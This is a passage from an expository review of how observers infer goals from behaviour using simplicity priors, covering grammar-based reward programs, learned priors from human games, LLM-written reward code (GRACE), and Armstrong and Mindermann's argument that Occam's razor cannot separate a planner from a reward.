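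In the factory experiment, participants inferred a maintenance procedure from a worker's movements. When one worker went to machine B and then to A, participants thought "B then A" was likely but kept open the possibility that C came next. The rival model combined a preference for short goals with a crude likelihood. Velez-Ginorio says that it relied too heavily on its complexity penalty and so missed a longer procedure that was still plausible. Across the whole experiment, its correlation with participants' judgments was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the behaviour is incomplete, a model of this kind predicts almost nothing about what people conclude.

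The size of these gaps is partly due to the design. For the second experiment, Velez-Ginorio kept the unfinished routes that changed the full model's predictions, so the pictures were ones in which its likelihood affected the predictions. The two accounts of the first experiment also differ on how the candidate desires were chosen. According to the 2017 paper, they were the three that the full model ranked highest, but according to the thesis, they were selected from the favourites of both models. Still, the direction of the gaps is the same in all three experiments, and the individual pictures show why.

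A more serious gap is that no experiment removed the length prior while keeping the full likelihood. The results show that people give a lot of weight to how an agent with a given goal would act, but not how much weight they give to the goal's length, or whether length matters to them at all once the likelihood is taken into account. The results also measure agreement rather than accuracy. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues generated the pictures by listing efficient routes, so there was no agent with a real desire to check anyone's guesses against.

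Velez-Ginorio and colleagues describe the length penalty only as a useful approximation. They suggest that each primitive may need its own prior, reflecting both how complex the concept it represents is and how often that concept helps explain what people do.

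## The view that the prior should be learned from human goals or human code

If every primitive needs its own prior, as Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest, one approach is to learn those priors from examples, either goals that people have set themselves or the large body of code that people have written. On this view, the number of symbols in a program is a poor guide to how plausible the goal is. For example, "Fetch the key, then open the door" is a far more common goal than "Stand on the third tile from the left", even though its program is longer in some grammars.

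In the grid world, "key, then switch" is five bits longer than "switch", so the observer needs two demonstrations to prefer it. If fetching the key first were a quarter as common in a collection of human goals as going straight for the switch, a prior learned from that collection would shrink the gap to two bits. One detour is four bits less surprising under the longer goal, so that goal would lead after a single demonstration.

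### Grammars with uncertain probabilities

An early step in this direction was *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008), which modelled how people learn a category such as "large and red" from a few labelled objects. The hypotheses are logical rules that sort objects into members and non-members, much as an accept-or-reject reward program sorts trajectories. As in the grid world, a probabilistic grammar generates the rules and makes longer ones less probable. The model assumes that any example may be an outlier, so each object that a rule misclassifies lowers the rule's likelihood by a constant factor.

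So far this is again a sum of length and surprise, and some evidence supports the length part. Goodman and colleagues cite a finding by Feldman, one of their co-authors, that the number of feature symbols in a rule predicts how hard the concept is for people to remember.

The departure concerns the probabilities of the grammar rules. In an ordinary probabilistic grammar, somebody fixes them in advance. Goodman and colleagues treat them as unknown and average over all possible values. If a choice has k options, and a derivation has already made that choice n times and picked a given option c times, the probability of picking it again becomes

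(c + 1) / (n + k).

Each use of an option therefore reduces the bits needed to use it again. In the grid world, which has four atoms, the goal "key, then switch, then key again" uses the key twice, while "key, then switch, then coin" uses three different atoms. With fixed probabilities of 1/4, the atoms take 6 bits in either goal. With uncertain probabilities, they take 5.9 bits in the first goal (1/4 × 1/5 × 2/6 = 1/60) and 6.9 in the second (1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/120). The goal that reuses an atom is then twice as probable, even though both programs have the same number of symbols.

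The model's predictions closely matched people's judgments in several classic experiments on categories, both on average and for individuals. It had no data on which concepts people use in daily life, so its prior favors reuse only within a single rule. Counting reuse across many rules would make the prior depend on experience. Library learning goes further by turning frequently reused fragments into new primitives.

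A grammar built by hand can easily give the shortest programs to the wrong goals. In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv simulated an agent that has to choose a goal before it knows where it will start. Its world contains three shapes with 5,832 possible configurations, and a sensible agent picks one that is easy to reach. In their grammar, symmetrical configurations such as "three circles" have short programs. The agent that sampled goals from this grammar mostly favoured the same configurations as a planner that had calculated how hard each one was to reach. Byers and colleagues call this a coincidence, because the shapes in this world happen to change in ways that make symmetrical configurations easy to reach. Under other rules, the same short programs would probably describe goals that are hard to achieve.

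### A score for human-likeness

The prior could be learned from people, using the 98 bedroom games that Davidson and colleagues collected. A game in their grammar must have a section on play and one on scoring, and may also have sections on setting up the room and on when the game ends. The section on play lists "preferences", each a pattern to look for in the recording. For throwing a ball into a bin, the pattern has three parts in order: at one moment the player holds the ball, then for a while the ball moves with nobody holding it, and then at one moment the ball is still and in the bin.

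Translating people's descriptions by hand can introduce errors, so Davidson and colleagues ran the programs on recordings of the participants at play. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own game's program and 56 satisfied every part. This reasonably supports the translations, given that nobody paid the participants to play well.

If one ignores which objects are involved, the patterns in the games contain 126 different building blocks, such as "an object is moving and nobody holds it". The games use these blocks very unevenly. The five most common account for 47.5 per cent of all uses, and 63 appear only once. The percentages imply about 525 uses in all. A code that treated the 126 blocks alike would use 7 bits for each. A code fitted to the frequencies would use about 3 bits for the most common block and about 9 for one that appears once. Two games with the same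 number of blocks could therefore have very different description lengths under the fitted code.

Davidson and colleagues did not build such a code. They trained a score for how human a game looks,

f(g) = θ · φ(g),

where φ(g) is a list of features of the game g, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and θ is a list of learned weights. The main text gives 89 features, while the appendix on training gives 50 for the final model. To learn the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting a random branch of the program and growing a new one from the grammar. They then adjusted the weights to minimise

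−log [ exp f(g⁺) / (exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻)) ],

where g⁺ is a human game and the sum runs over damaged ones. Put differently, the model has to pick the real game out of a line-up of 1,025. The damaged copies are grammatical and often similar in size to the original, so size alone would not get it far.

The feature with the largest weight measured how familiar a game's sequence of symbols is. It is the average log score per symbol under a simple language model, trained on the human games, that predicts each symbol from the previous four. Other large weights went to the same measure for individual sections, the share of the game's conditions that some participant had brought about in play, and whether the game uses every variable and preference it defines. Misused quantifiers, repeated variables and redundant expressions lowered a game's score the most.

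Program size has only a weak effect on this score. For each section, the features record which of five size bands the number of symbols falls into, and likewise for the depth of nesting. Each band has its own learned weight, so a medium-sized section can score higher than a tiny one. Of the ten features with the largest weights, the only ones about size indicate a missing or minimal setup section. Averaging also removes most of the length penalty that the familiarity measure would otherwise impose. For example, if one game has 20 symbols, another has 40, and each symbol has probability 1/4, then a code based on these probabilities takes 40 bits for the first game and 80 for the second. The longer game is 2^40 times less probable, but both games have the same average score.

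For the same reason, the score cannot serve as a prior as it stands. Its features lie between 0 and 1, so exp f(g) never falls below some positive number. The grammar generates infinitely many games, so the sum of exp f(g) over all of them is infinite and cannot be normalized into probabilities. Any prior over an infinite grammar must eventually give long programs very little weight, whatever data it comes from. One could multiply exp f(g) by the grammar's own probability for the game, but this would reintroduce a length penalty. Davidson and colleagues hope to use their goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals, so they still have to turn the score into a probability distribution.

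### Generating new games

To test the score, Davidson and colleagues searched for new games that scored well. They divided the space of games into 2,000 cells according to whether a game has a setup section, how many preferences it has, and which of nine typical patterns those preferences resemble. The search kept the highest-scoring game found so far in each cell. It began with random games from the grammar, then picked a stored game and altered it or crossed it with another, repeating this step about six million times. Of the final 2,000 games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game.

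For comparison, they fitted the grammar's rule probabilities to the human games and then sampled the same number of games directly from the grammar. These samples filled few cells and scored poorly, which is evidence against a plain grammar prior, even a fitted one, as a source of human-like goals. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the search maximised the same score that was used to judge both sets of games.

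A second comparison is more convincing. Davidson and colleagues retrained the score on 78 of the human games and applied it to the other 20. The unseen games averaged 36.55 and the training games 36.58, so the score reflected something that human games share.

They also asked 100 people to rate games without telling them where each game came from. A game is "matched" if its cell also contains a human game, and "unmatched" otherwise.

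| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |

The differences between human and matched games were not statistically significant, but the raters agreed so little that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Their agreement on human-likeness was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The matched games were not simply copies of the human games, since on average only about a third of the recorded play that satisfied some part of either game in a pair satisfied parts of both.

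The unmatched games are the harder test for a learned prior. Raters found them clearly less human, even though they scored well on f and Davidson and colleagues had left the ten lowest-scoring ones out of the analysis. Often the parts of a game made sense individually but didn't fit together, as in one that combined throwing golf balls with an unrelated block-stacking task. The score is a decent guide near the 98 examples but a worse one further away, where an observer would most need help.

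Games with higher scores tended to be rated as more human-like, fun and clear, but less creative and difficult. The top-scoring games were mostly simple ball-throwing games, the most common kind in the data. The scores therefore favored simple goals without an explicit penalty on length, because the goals people invented most often in a room full of balls happened to be simple.

### Goal inference with no prior

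Unlike the first study, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, involved working out people's goals from their behaviour. It used a game in which the player launches a ball among bins, conveyor belts and portals. Participants invented 394 goals for the game, assigned points to different outcomes, and recorded at least six shots at each goal. A language model made a first translation of each goal into a program, and the researchers checked and corrected it.

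A shot consists of a power from 1 to 100 per cent and an angle in whole degrees, so there are only 36,000 possible shots. For each of 354 goals with enough usable data, the researchers simulated every shot and recorded the points it would earn. They blurred these values slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit, and converted them into probabilities with the usual noisy-rational formula. Inference then means choosing, from N goals that people made for the same level, the goal that gives the highest probability to the shots one of those people recorded.

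Davidson and colleagues tested the method with two to eight candidate goals, using 200 random sets of goals for each of ten versions of the levels. Guessing would be right half the time with two candidates and one time in eight with eight. The method did substantially better than chance for every number of candidates, and on every level when choosing among four, though the researchers describe it as "far from perfect".

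The fit statistics help explain why. A random shot has a surprise of 10.49 in natural-log units. Under the goal the participant had in mind, the average was 9.61 for goals held out from the fitting and 9.76 for the rest. If these averages also use natural logarithms, each shot favours the true goal over random shooting by only 1.1 to 1.3 bits, and six shots favour it by about 6 to 8 bits.

The method has no prior over goals, but this experiment does not show that goal inference can do without one. The researchers drew the candidate goals at random, and each goal in a set took its turn as the true one. All candidates were therefore equally likely to be right, regardless of program length, so a uniform prior was correct for this test.

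The list of candidates already contained a human prior, because every goal on it was one that some person had thought worth trying. An open-ended search would also include programs that nobody would choose, and some of them would fit the data better than the true goal. For example, a program that awards points only for the six recorded shots would make those shots far more probable than any goal in the dataset would. Six to eight bits of evidence will not rule out such a program, so a prior would matter a great deal in this kind of search. In the small grid-world grammar, one additional condition added five bits to a program's description length, a penalty that would offset most of the evidence from six shots.

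The study shows that programs written to describe people's goals also predict their behaviour to some extent, but it also gives a reason for caution about penalising length. Goals with more preferences tended to have a wider range of possible scores and more shots that earned something, which suggests that people often add conditions as small bonuses. One participant gave ten points for landing the ball in a basket and two for breaking a box. Someone aiming for the basket would shoot in much the same way with or without the bonus, so a length penalty would tend to delete the box clause even though the participant meant it.

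### Language models as the source of candidates

Ninety-eight games, or even 394, are a small sample of human goals. The code that a language model is trained on contains far more examples of what people ask programs to check. GRACE, the method of Sapora and colleagues, uses such a model to write and revise candidate rewards in Python.

The search starts with expert trajectories and random ones. Each reward function r that the language model writes receives a fitness,

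f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a | s)),

where the two averages run over expert states and other states, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the action in question. Fitness is high when expert states get high rewards and other states get low ones. Nothing in the formula depends on how long the program is. At each step, the search picks existing programs with a probability that rises with their fitness, has the language model correct them, and keeps the fittest. In some experiments it also trains an agent on the best reward so far and adds that agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes.

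The first tests used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs separated expert from random states perfectly on held-out data in all 20 tasks. Sapora and colleagues then trained new agents on these rewards and compared their success rates with those of agents trained on the true reward and on a reward from GAIL, an established method in which a neural network learns to tell expert behaviour from the learner's.

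| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open a door given its location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
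| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE can beat the true reward because the true reward arrives only at the end, while a program can also reward progress towards the goal. The figures of 8 and 2,000 overstate GRACE's advantage over GAIL, because GAIL's network had to work from images of the grid, while GRACE's programs read an array that lists the type and colour of every object.

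The three tasks marked as new matter most for a prior that comes from a language model. BabyAI is public, so its code may be in the training data, and Sapora and colleagues designed these tasks to avoid that problem. Two of them are of little use as tests because even the true reward hardly ever produced a successful agent. On the third, GRACE's reward did less than half as well as the true one, although it had separated expert from random states perfectly. This suggests that the model's familiarity with BabyAI explains GRACE's success elsewhere, but one task is too few to settle the question.

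In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the programs had to reward simulated bodies for moving well. On a one-legged hopper, GRACE achieved an average return of 2,143, close to the 2,212 achieved with the true reward. On a four-legged walker called Ant, it reached 5,707 with one language model and 6,085 with another, compared with 5,521 for GAIL and 6,239 for the true reward. On the humanoid, it reached at most 5,921, below GAIL's 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models struggle to interpret long lists of numbers. GAIL had 200 trajectories, but the paper does not give the number for GRACE. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

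The third domain was the Clock app on Android phones. Sapora and colleagues used 12 human demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks, and kept a fifth of the demonstrations for testing. The programs again separated positive from negative examples perfectly, but this was a fairly easy test because the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator. They also trained agents on three clock tasks in the AndroidWorld simulator, but plot only the average success over the three.

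When a single reward had to cover many BabyAI tasks, the programs came to share functions. The search created many new functions in the first ten generations and few afterwards, and later programs repeatedly called existing ones, such as a function that finds the agent's position. This reuse is useful, but the language model was at least partly following instructions. Sapora and colleagues say that the library of shared functions emerges naturally, yet they prompted the model to write "utility functions for reusable reward components" and, in later rounds, to reuse existing ones where possible.

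### Does code regularise itself?

Sapora and colleagues say that GRACE benefits from "implicit regularization through its symbolic reward representation". Regularisation is anything that keeps a learner from fitting accidents of its data. The claim would explain how eight demonstrations can suffice without a length penalty, but writing rewards as code does not by itself prevent overfitting. A Python program can store the expert states from training and return 100 for those states and 0 for all others. Its fitness on the training data would be as high as any program's, but it would fail on every new state. The fitness formula would not penalise this program, whereas a length penalty would, because the stored states make it long.

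GRACE avoids such programs because the language model seldom writes them. Programmers do not usually write reward functions as lists of memorised states, and the prompts ask for code that is "generic enough to handle variations". Elsewhere in the paper, Sapora and colleagues credit the "strong priors and reasoning capabilities" of language models. The language model also gets help from the task instruction, which already states much of the goal and which the reward program takes as an input. The program for the clock app, for instance, reads the requested duration from the instruction and checks whether the screen shows it.

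Separating these influences would require running the same search with random code edits in place of a language model, with the instructions removed, or with a length term added to the fitness. Sapora and colleagues report none of these comparisons, so their results don't show how much the language model's proposals contribute compared with a length penalty.

The printed programs suggest that the regularisation is uneven. The reward for the hopper adds up 14 terms over nine unnamed features of the state. Most of the terms penalise values that are more typical of the learner than of the expert, so the program seems to describe the training data. It also penalises negative values of either of the first two features, although its comments call this a bonus. The code adds twice the smaller of 0 and the feature, which is negative whenever the feature is. The agents still learned to hop, but the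 mistake undermines one of the main reasons for writing rewards as code, which is that people can read them and see what they do.

The timer program runs to about 220 lines, including unused functions that check whether a timer is running and whether the keypad is open. A length penalty would remove these functions without worsening the fit. But most of the program deals with the many ways a duration can appear on the screen, even though the goal, a timer set to the requested time, is simple. The length of such a program mainly reflects how awkward the input is, which supports the view that raw length is a poor measure of plausibility.

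GRACE's errors are the kind one would expect from a preference for short programs, because they leave out conditions. In the task with two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. In the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls regardless of where they landed. But the prior may not be the cause, because in BabyAI only the last state of each expert trajectory counts as a positive example. By then both doors are open, and the only evidence of the order is the agent's position at the second door. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a suitable negative example, such as a trajectory with the wrong order, easily fixes these errors.

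### The case for a prior one can write down

Someone who prefers an explicit penalty can object that nobody can inspect the prior in a language model. With a grammar, an observer can calculate that one goal's description is five bits longer than another's, and how many demonstrations would outweigh that difference. GRACE provides no such number, because its prior consists of the programs the language model tends to write after a particular prompt and the changes it then tends to make. If a kind of goal never comes up in 2,000 calls, the search will not find it, and the output will not show that it was missing.

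The objection has a partial answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to a whole program. As with a grammar, that probability corresponds to a description length, but in a code learned from human writing. One of the models that GRACE used on MuJoCo, Qwen3-Coder-30B, has public weights, so anyone could compute these lengths and add them to the surprise. The lengths would still depend on the prompt, and the probability of a goal would be spread over all the ways of writing it. Unlike with a grammar, no one could explain why a given goal has a short description.

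Such lengths would also make the Occam bound applicable, provided that the language model's training data did not include the demonstrations or the benchmark's own reward code. But the bound would guarantee little at the scale of these experiments. Suppose a program has 300 tokens that take half a bit each, or 150 bits in total. With 16 labelled trajectories, the bound on the error rate is 6.7, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take more than 2,100 trajectories. GRACE's results with eight demonstrations must therefore depend heavily on the language model making good guesses to begin with.

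A more basic objection is that a prior learned from people favours goals that people commonly have or write down. This helps when the agent is a person setting a timer, but it makes the goal harder to infer when the agent wants something unusual. The lower creativity ratings of Davidson and colleagues' high-scoring games are weak evidence of this problem. If a learned prior makes the true goal a million times less probable than a familiar rival, the gap is 20 bits. At four bits per demonstration, as in the key-and-switch example, closing it takes five demonstrations.

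This objection also applies, at least partly, to hand-built grammars. Davidson and colleagues developed theirs by going back and forth between the participants' descriptions and the rules, adding whatever the games required. "The ball is in the bin" takes few symbols to express in that grammar because people in a room with balls and a bin kept describing games that needed it. A length penalty in such a grammar therefore also reflects human habits, although the person who chose the primitives may never have measured them.

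## The view that no simplicity prior can recover a goal from behaviour alone

Hand-built grammars and learned priors both rank goals, and both require the observer to specify how a goal leads to behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that if the observer has to infer this link too, a preference for short descriptions fails to find the goal, however much behaviour the observer sees.

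Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward and a planner. The reward R assigns a number to each action in each state. The planner p takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skills, habits and errors. The agent's policy is π = p(R), and any planner and reward that together produce π are compatible with its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, even for situations that never came up, so their argument does not depend on a shortage of data.

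If any planner is allowed, every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner returns that policy whatever reward it receives. A helper who guesses the reward can therefore go badly wrong. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward. A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around results like this, called no-free-lunch theorems, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it doesn't here.

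### Three degenerate pairs

They construct three pairs that fit any policy π and reveal nothing about what the agent wants:

- an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the greedy planner's reward.

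The agent wants nothing under the indifferent reading and wants to do exactly what it does under the greedy reading. It wants to do anything other than what it does under the anti-greedy reading, and so fails at every step.

The anti-greedy pair is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward R to the policy p produces from −R. If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = π as well, so every compatible pair has a counterpart with the opposite reward and the same behaviour.

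All these pairs have short descriptions. Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair has K bits. Running it produces a planner and a reward, and applying the planner to the reward produces π. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair, for example "ignore the reward and do this" or "give reward 1 if the action matches". These instructions take at most c bits, where c is the same for every agent. Each of the three degenerate pairs therefore takes at most K + c bits, which is within c bits of the minimum. A pair and its opposite twin also differ by at most c bits, since negating twice restores the original.

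The informal simplicity theorem goes further, stating that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the "reasonable" pair, which matches human judgements of what the person wants and where they go wrong. It also states that the reasonable pair is about as simple as its twin with the opposite reward. The proof establishes the claim about the twin and shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. The claim that the reasonable pair is well above that minimum rests on a separate argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture.

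They also concede that the theorem is false in some programming languages. For example, one could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs a very long description. They exclude such languages by requiring the basic operations to have short descriptions, so that c is small. This seems fair for ordinary languages, where finding the action with the highest reward, for instance, takes a loop, a comparison and a stored value.

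*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) gives no figure for the constant c, and under a prior of 2^(−length) a gap of only 10 bits makes one pair 1,024 times as probable as another. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer made a similar complaint about the submitted version, writing that the constant could be large and that the number of pairs at least as simple as the degenerate ones grows exponentially with it. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation of why the reasonable pair is complex.

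Penalising running time as well as length does not remove the problem. The indifferent planner runs as fast as π. The greedy planner is slower because it computes π once for every available action, but if it can read the reward's source code, it can extract π and run it only once. Penalising only the reward or only the planner also fails, because a zero reward is about as short as a reward can be, and a greedy planner is about as short as any planner.

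### Flipping the sign in the grid world

The grid-world code did not encode the planner because the observer assumed a noisy-rational agent. Suppose we add two bits to each description. One encodes whether the agent seeks or avoids reward, and the other encodes whether the reward is the goal as written or its negative. "Seek then(key held, switch on)" and "avoid the negative of then(key held, switch on)" now both take 10 bits.

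No demonstration can distinguish an agent that seeks a reward from one that avoids the negated reward. In the noisy-rational formula, the probability of an action depends on β·Q. Turning a seeker into an avoider changes the sign of β, and negating the reward changes the sign of Q, so the product stays the same. After two demonstrations, the goal "key, then switch" had a posterior probability of 73 per cent. With avoiders included, that probability splits into 36 per cent for an agent that wants this outcome and 36 per cent for one that wants to prevent it but is very bad at doing so. After two hundred demonstrations, the split would be about 50 to 50, and an assistant relying on this inference would still have no more reason to hand the agent the key than to hide it.

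The observer can assign avoiders a lower prior probability. If the code gives them a probability of 1/16, seeking is 15 times as probable as avoiding, and it remains so after any number of demonstrations. Favouring seekers is sensible, since few agents work hard against their own goals, but the factor of 15 comes entirely from whoever wrote the code.

Opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour even when the planner is competent rather than perverse. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Alice is competent in both cases, and in this hand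 the two rewards are exact negatives. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help distinguish them, but only if one assumes that she then acts on what she wants.

The indifferent planner does worse in the grid world. If a route has 15 moves, each in one of four directions, listing them takes 30 bits, compared with 10 for the sensible pair. The indifferent planner has a short description only in a language that can also express "do what a seeker of this goal would do", as a general-purpose language can.

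### What reward searches assume

Reward searches get usable answers because they fix the planner before they start. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues and Velez-Ginorio and colleagues both assume a noisy-rational agent, so their length penalties compare goals, not planner-reward pairs. In GRACE, the search for Python rewards by Sapora and colleagues, a program scores well if it rates the expert's states above other states, which presupposes that experts get what they want. An optional step has the language model pick out the expert states that solve the task, which also requires a judgement about what the expert was trying to do. Economists often assume in addition that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities of events, as Rawat and Rust explain.

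Fixing the planner makes the problem much easier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour then determines a reward that depends only on states, up to an added constant, provided that, roughly, the agent's actions lead to sufficiently different states. Rewards that depend on both states and actions remain ambiguous, and the logarithm of the agent's own policy still fits perfectly, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also proves. That reward closely resembles the greedy planner's reward for doing whatever was done. A length penalty helps here because a program for that reward has to contain the whole policy, while a program for "switch on" doesn't.

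An observer that assumes the wrong planner can infer the wrong goal. Suppose the agent wants only the switch on but mistakenly believes that the switch won't work without the key, so it fetches the key every time. The noisy-rational observer prefers "key, then switch" after two demonstrations and becomes more confident with each new one. If the observer could add the false belief to the planner for five bits, then "switch on" plus the belief would take eight bits and explain the detours equally well. The two explanations call for different help, since an agent with the false belief would benefit from learning that it doesn't need the key.

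### Is the reasonable pair really longer?

If the reasonable pair were the shortest compatible pair, a search through pairs in order of length would find it first. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to doubt that it is, one of which is that human error is intricate. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get such details right, because it implies how far the person falls short of what would serve them best in every situation. The indifferent and greedy pairs make this shortfall zero everywhere, and the anti-greedy pair makes it the same at every step.

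They also argue that the policy does not determine what counts as an error. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices in some gambling puzzles are rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A division of behaviour into wants and errors therefore contains information about whoever made it. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for making this division without finding one.

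Critics reply that these arguments show only that the reasonable pair is complex. The behaviour is complex too, and the reasonable pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. If people have something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for their policy may compute both. The degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, would then contain the reasonable pair plus a few bits of extra code. That code might take 10 bits, which would make the reasonable pair about a thousand times as probable under the prior. The pair that negates both the planner and the reward might need 3 extra bits for its two minus signs, which would make the reasonable pair 8 times as probable. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is consistent with these possibilities.

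The critics also object that the argument would imply that physicists can't use simplicity to find laws, which they do successfully. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. By the same construction, a single law stating that this history happens, paired with empty initial conditions, would be almost as short as the shortest pair. One answer is that experiments apply the same laws to many different starting conditions, whereas an observer sees a person's planner working on only one reward. Another is that a physicist who only wants predictions doesn't need to separate laws from initial conditions, but someone who wants to help a person do better does need to separate the planner from the reward. This second answer is weaker, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and that depends on how they separate the two.

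Nobody has calculated the relevant description lengths for a human being, so the dispute is still open. The critics' hypothesis is most plausible for agents whose designers wrote the goal and the planner as separate pieces of code, such as a simulated robot that computes the shortest path to a green block. It is less plausible for people, whose brains may have no clear boundary between planning and wanting. Even if the critics are right, the choice of description language determines the odds between pairs of planner and goal that fit the behaviour, and further observation cannot change those odds.

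### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

People regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They propose building these assumptions into the inference.

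Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers how many such assumptions an algorithm would need. In an optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", are enough for the algorithm to begin to interpret psychology papers, novels and everything else people have written about what they want. It can't start from the writing alone, because writing is also behaviour. If somebody says "I wish I exercised more" but spends hours watching television, the indifferent planner is as consistent with the statement as with the television watching.

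In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences overlap too much for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. An algorithm that learned from labelled cases of anchoring might misclassify racial bias or hindsight bias, which seem to be different in kind from anchoring. A more intelligent algorithm would not help if the categories are poorly separated.

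In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people act more impatiently than they say they prefer to, so the difference may reveal a bias. The comparison could reduce the number of labels needed, though it assumes that whatever action and approval have in common is the preference.

### Agents and devices

The indifferent planner describes behaviour without a goal, which is sometimes the right description, as with a falling stone. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a calculation to choose between describing a system as a device, which maps what it senses directly to an action, and as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. The observer gives each description a prior probability of one half, then compares how well each predicts a recorded path.

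In the grid world, a device reacts to the cell in front of it and its last move. An agent takes the best route to one of four coloured balloons but makes errors at an unknown rate. The table gives the surprise of several paths in natural-log units, and lower surprise is better.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
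| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 92.1 |

The straight path favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The last path favours the device hypothesis, but only because the agent is assumed to keep the same goal throughout. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, the surprise under the agent hypothesis fell from 92.1 to 30.3, making it by far the better explanation. So the assumed planner can determine whether the observer finds a goal at all.

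The agent description also has an advantage, because the length of its planner isn't counted and it has only four possible goals. If both kinds of description had to be complete programs, describing an agent as a device would add at most the length of a general-purpose planner, another fixed constant like c. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

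### Short programs without a reward

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) predicts behaviour without inferring a reward. An observer can predict what a pedestrian at a crossing will do in the next few seconds from a routine, "wait for the green light, then go", without knowing where the pedestrian is heading. The paper's method, ROTE, searches for short Python programs that take in what the agent observes and return its next action.

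The ROTE paper justifies its preference for short programs with Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors. The bound suits ROTE better than it suits a search for rewards, because ROTE only has to predict actions. But the bound applies to an average over all programs, and ROTE averages about 30 programs written by a language model.

ROTE's prior probability for a program is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to each of the program's tokens, which amounts to a learned description length rather than a count of bits. The prompt asks for concise code, but it also contains the recorded behaviour, so the "prior" already depends on the data. ROTE then uses the same data again to score each program's fit, giving probability 1 − ε to the action the program chooses and splitting ε among the other actions. It predicts the next action by a vote in which each program's weight is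 its posterior probability.

Jha and colleagues report a correlation between shorter programs and more accurate predictions across runs with different numbers of candidates. They did not test what happens without the pressure towards brevity.

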